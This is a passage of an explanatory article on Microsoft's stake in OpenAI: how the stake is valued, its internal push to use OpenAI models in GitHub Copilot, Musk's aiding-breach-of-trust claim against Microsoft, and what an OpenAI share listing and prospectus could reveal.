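At the price Amazon agreed to in February, Microsoft's quarter of OpenAI was worth roughly $200 billion. Microsoft's balance sheet listed only $24.6 billion for all its shareholdings without a public market price, including its OpenAI stake. Most of what Microsoft has gained from OpenAI's rising value has therefore never appeared in its profits. By contrast, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the June quarter alone, presumably because its Anthropic stake is too small for the equity method and Microsoft can adjust the stake's value when new investors pay a higher price.

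The fall in Microsoft's stake to 25% also suggests that it stayed out of OpenAI's February funding round, which it could reportedly still have joined. Microsoft's total commitment remained at $13 billion. If the round went ahead without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, a 27% stake would have shrunk to about 24.5%, close to the figure Microsoft reported.

### Microsoft's own models

In June 2026, Microsoft added to its in-house MAI models. It also offered its cloud customers more than 11,000 models from various developers, according to The Next Web. GitHub Copilot had passed 50 million users and could run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, the Chinese company Moonshot and Microsoft itself. Microsoft publicly promoted open-weight models and warned that a few closed ones could capture the value of entire industries, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends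 on OpenAI for 70 percent*.

Inside Microsoft, however, Jay Parikh, who runs the company's CoreAI engineering group, told staff in a memo to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in GitHub Copilot most of the time. His reason, as quoted by The Next Web, was that using OpenAI's models more "helps us get greater value from our token investment". Model developers usually charge by the token, which is a small piece of text.

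The memo makes financial sense. Microsoft has to pay Anthropic when its engineers use Claude, but it pays only to run Sol, because its licence from OpenAI lasts until 2032. MAI models are also free of outside fees, so Parikh presumably thought Sol was better for most coding work. Microsoft's engineers have little reason to settle for a weaker in-house model when the company can use OpenAI's on nearly the same terms.

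Microsoft depends on OpenAI both as a supplier of models and as a customer for computing, and the 70% estimate measures only its dependence on OpenAI as a customer. The Next Web took the estimate as a sign that Microsoft's attempt to spread its risk had failed, but if Microsoft replaced every OpenAI model in its products with one of its own, OpenAI's computing bill would stay the same. The percentage will fall only if Microsoft sells more AI services to other customers or OpenAI buys less from Azure.

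### Musk's case against Microsoft

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. He claimed that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Under a charitable trust, money given for a stated purpose has to be used for that purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI less than $45 million, argued that it had accepted donations for open, nonprofit research and then used what it built to enrich investors.

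Microsoft had never promised Musk anything, so his case against it depended on what it knew and did. California law can hold a company liable for helping another party break a legal duty, but Musk had to show that the breach occurred, that Microsoft knew about it, and that Microsoft gave substantial help. The evidence was stronger on some of these points than on others.

| What Musk had to show | Evidence for Musk | Evidence for Microsoft |
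|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke a duty to use its assets for charity | It promised in 2015 to share its patents, then licensed GPT-3 exclusively | The nonprofit kept control of the company and would receive any profits above the caps |
| Microsoft knew | Scott wondered in 2018 whether the large donors knew about OpenAI's commercial plans | Scott testified that he meant Hoffman, who went on to invest in the new company |
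| Microsoft gave substantial help | It committed $13 billion, supplied the computing and pressed OpenAI to earn revenue | It took a large risk, and OpenAI's board did not have to follow its advice |

Of the three, Microsoft's help was the easiest for Musk to prove, because donations could not have paid for training OpenAI's models. Microsoft's knowledge was harder to prove. Scott's email shows that he had doubts about what donors had been told, but that does not prove he knew OpenAI was breaking a legal duty. Microsoft could also point out that OpenAI had publicly explained its capped-profit structure four months before the 2019 investment.

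Musk's September 2020 tweet that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" helped him show that his objection was sincere, but it also suggested that he had known the main facts for almost four years before he sued. Such claims have time limits, and even a valid one can fail if it is filed too late.

Musk's lawsuit threatened Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as well as its money, because he had tried to stop the recapitalisation that gave Microsoft its shares. Microsoft's annual report of late July 2026, after the trial, still described the recapitalisation as complete and valued the stake on that basis.

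### OpenAI's plan to list its shares

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. American rules let a company send a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and revise it in private, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

Listing OpenAI on an American exchange would raise money from new shareholders and, if it happened by the end of 2028, trigger whatever remained of Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Microsoft could sell its OpenAI shares far more easily once any initial ban on sales by existing shareholders had expired. Microsoft's reported profits would still not follow OpenAI's share price as long as it used the equity method.

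The prospectus could be just as useful to outsiders. OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with any shareholder that owns more than 5%, which includes Microsoft. Companies also normally have to attach their most important contracts, though they can black out some commercial details. Investors might learn how the $38 billion cap works, whether Microsoft still has access to OpenAI's research methods, and what "cannot and chooses not to" means in the contract.
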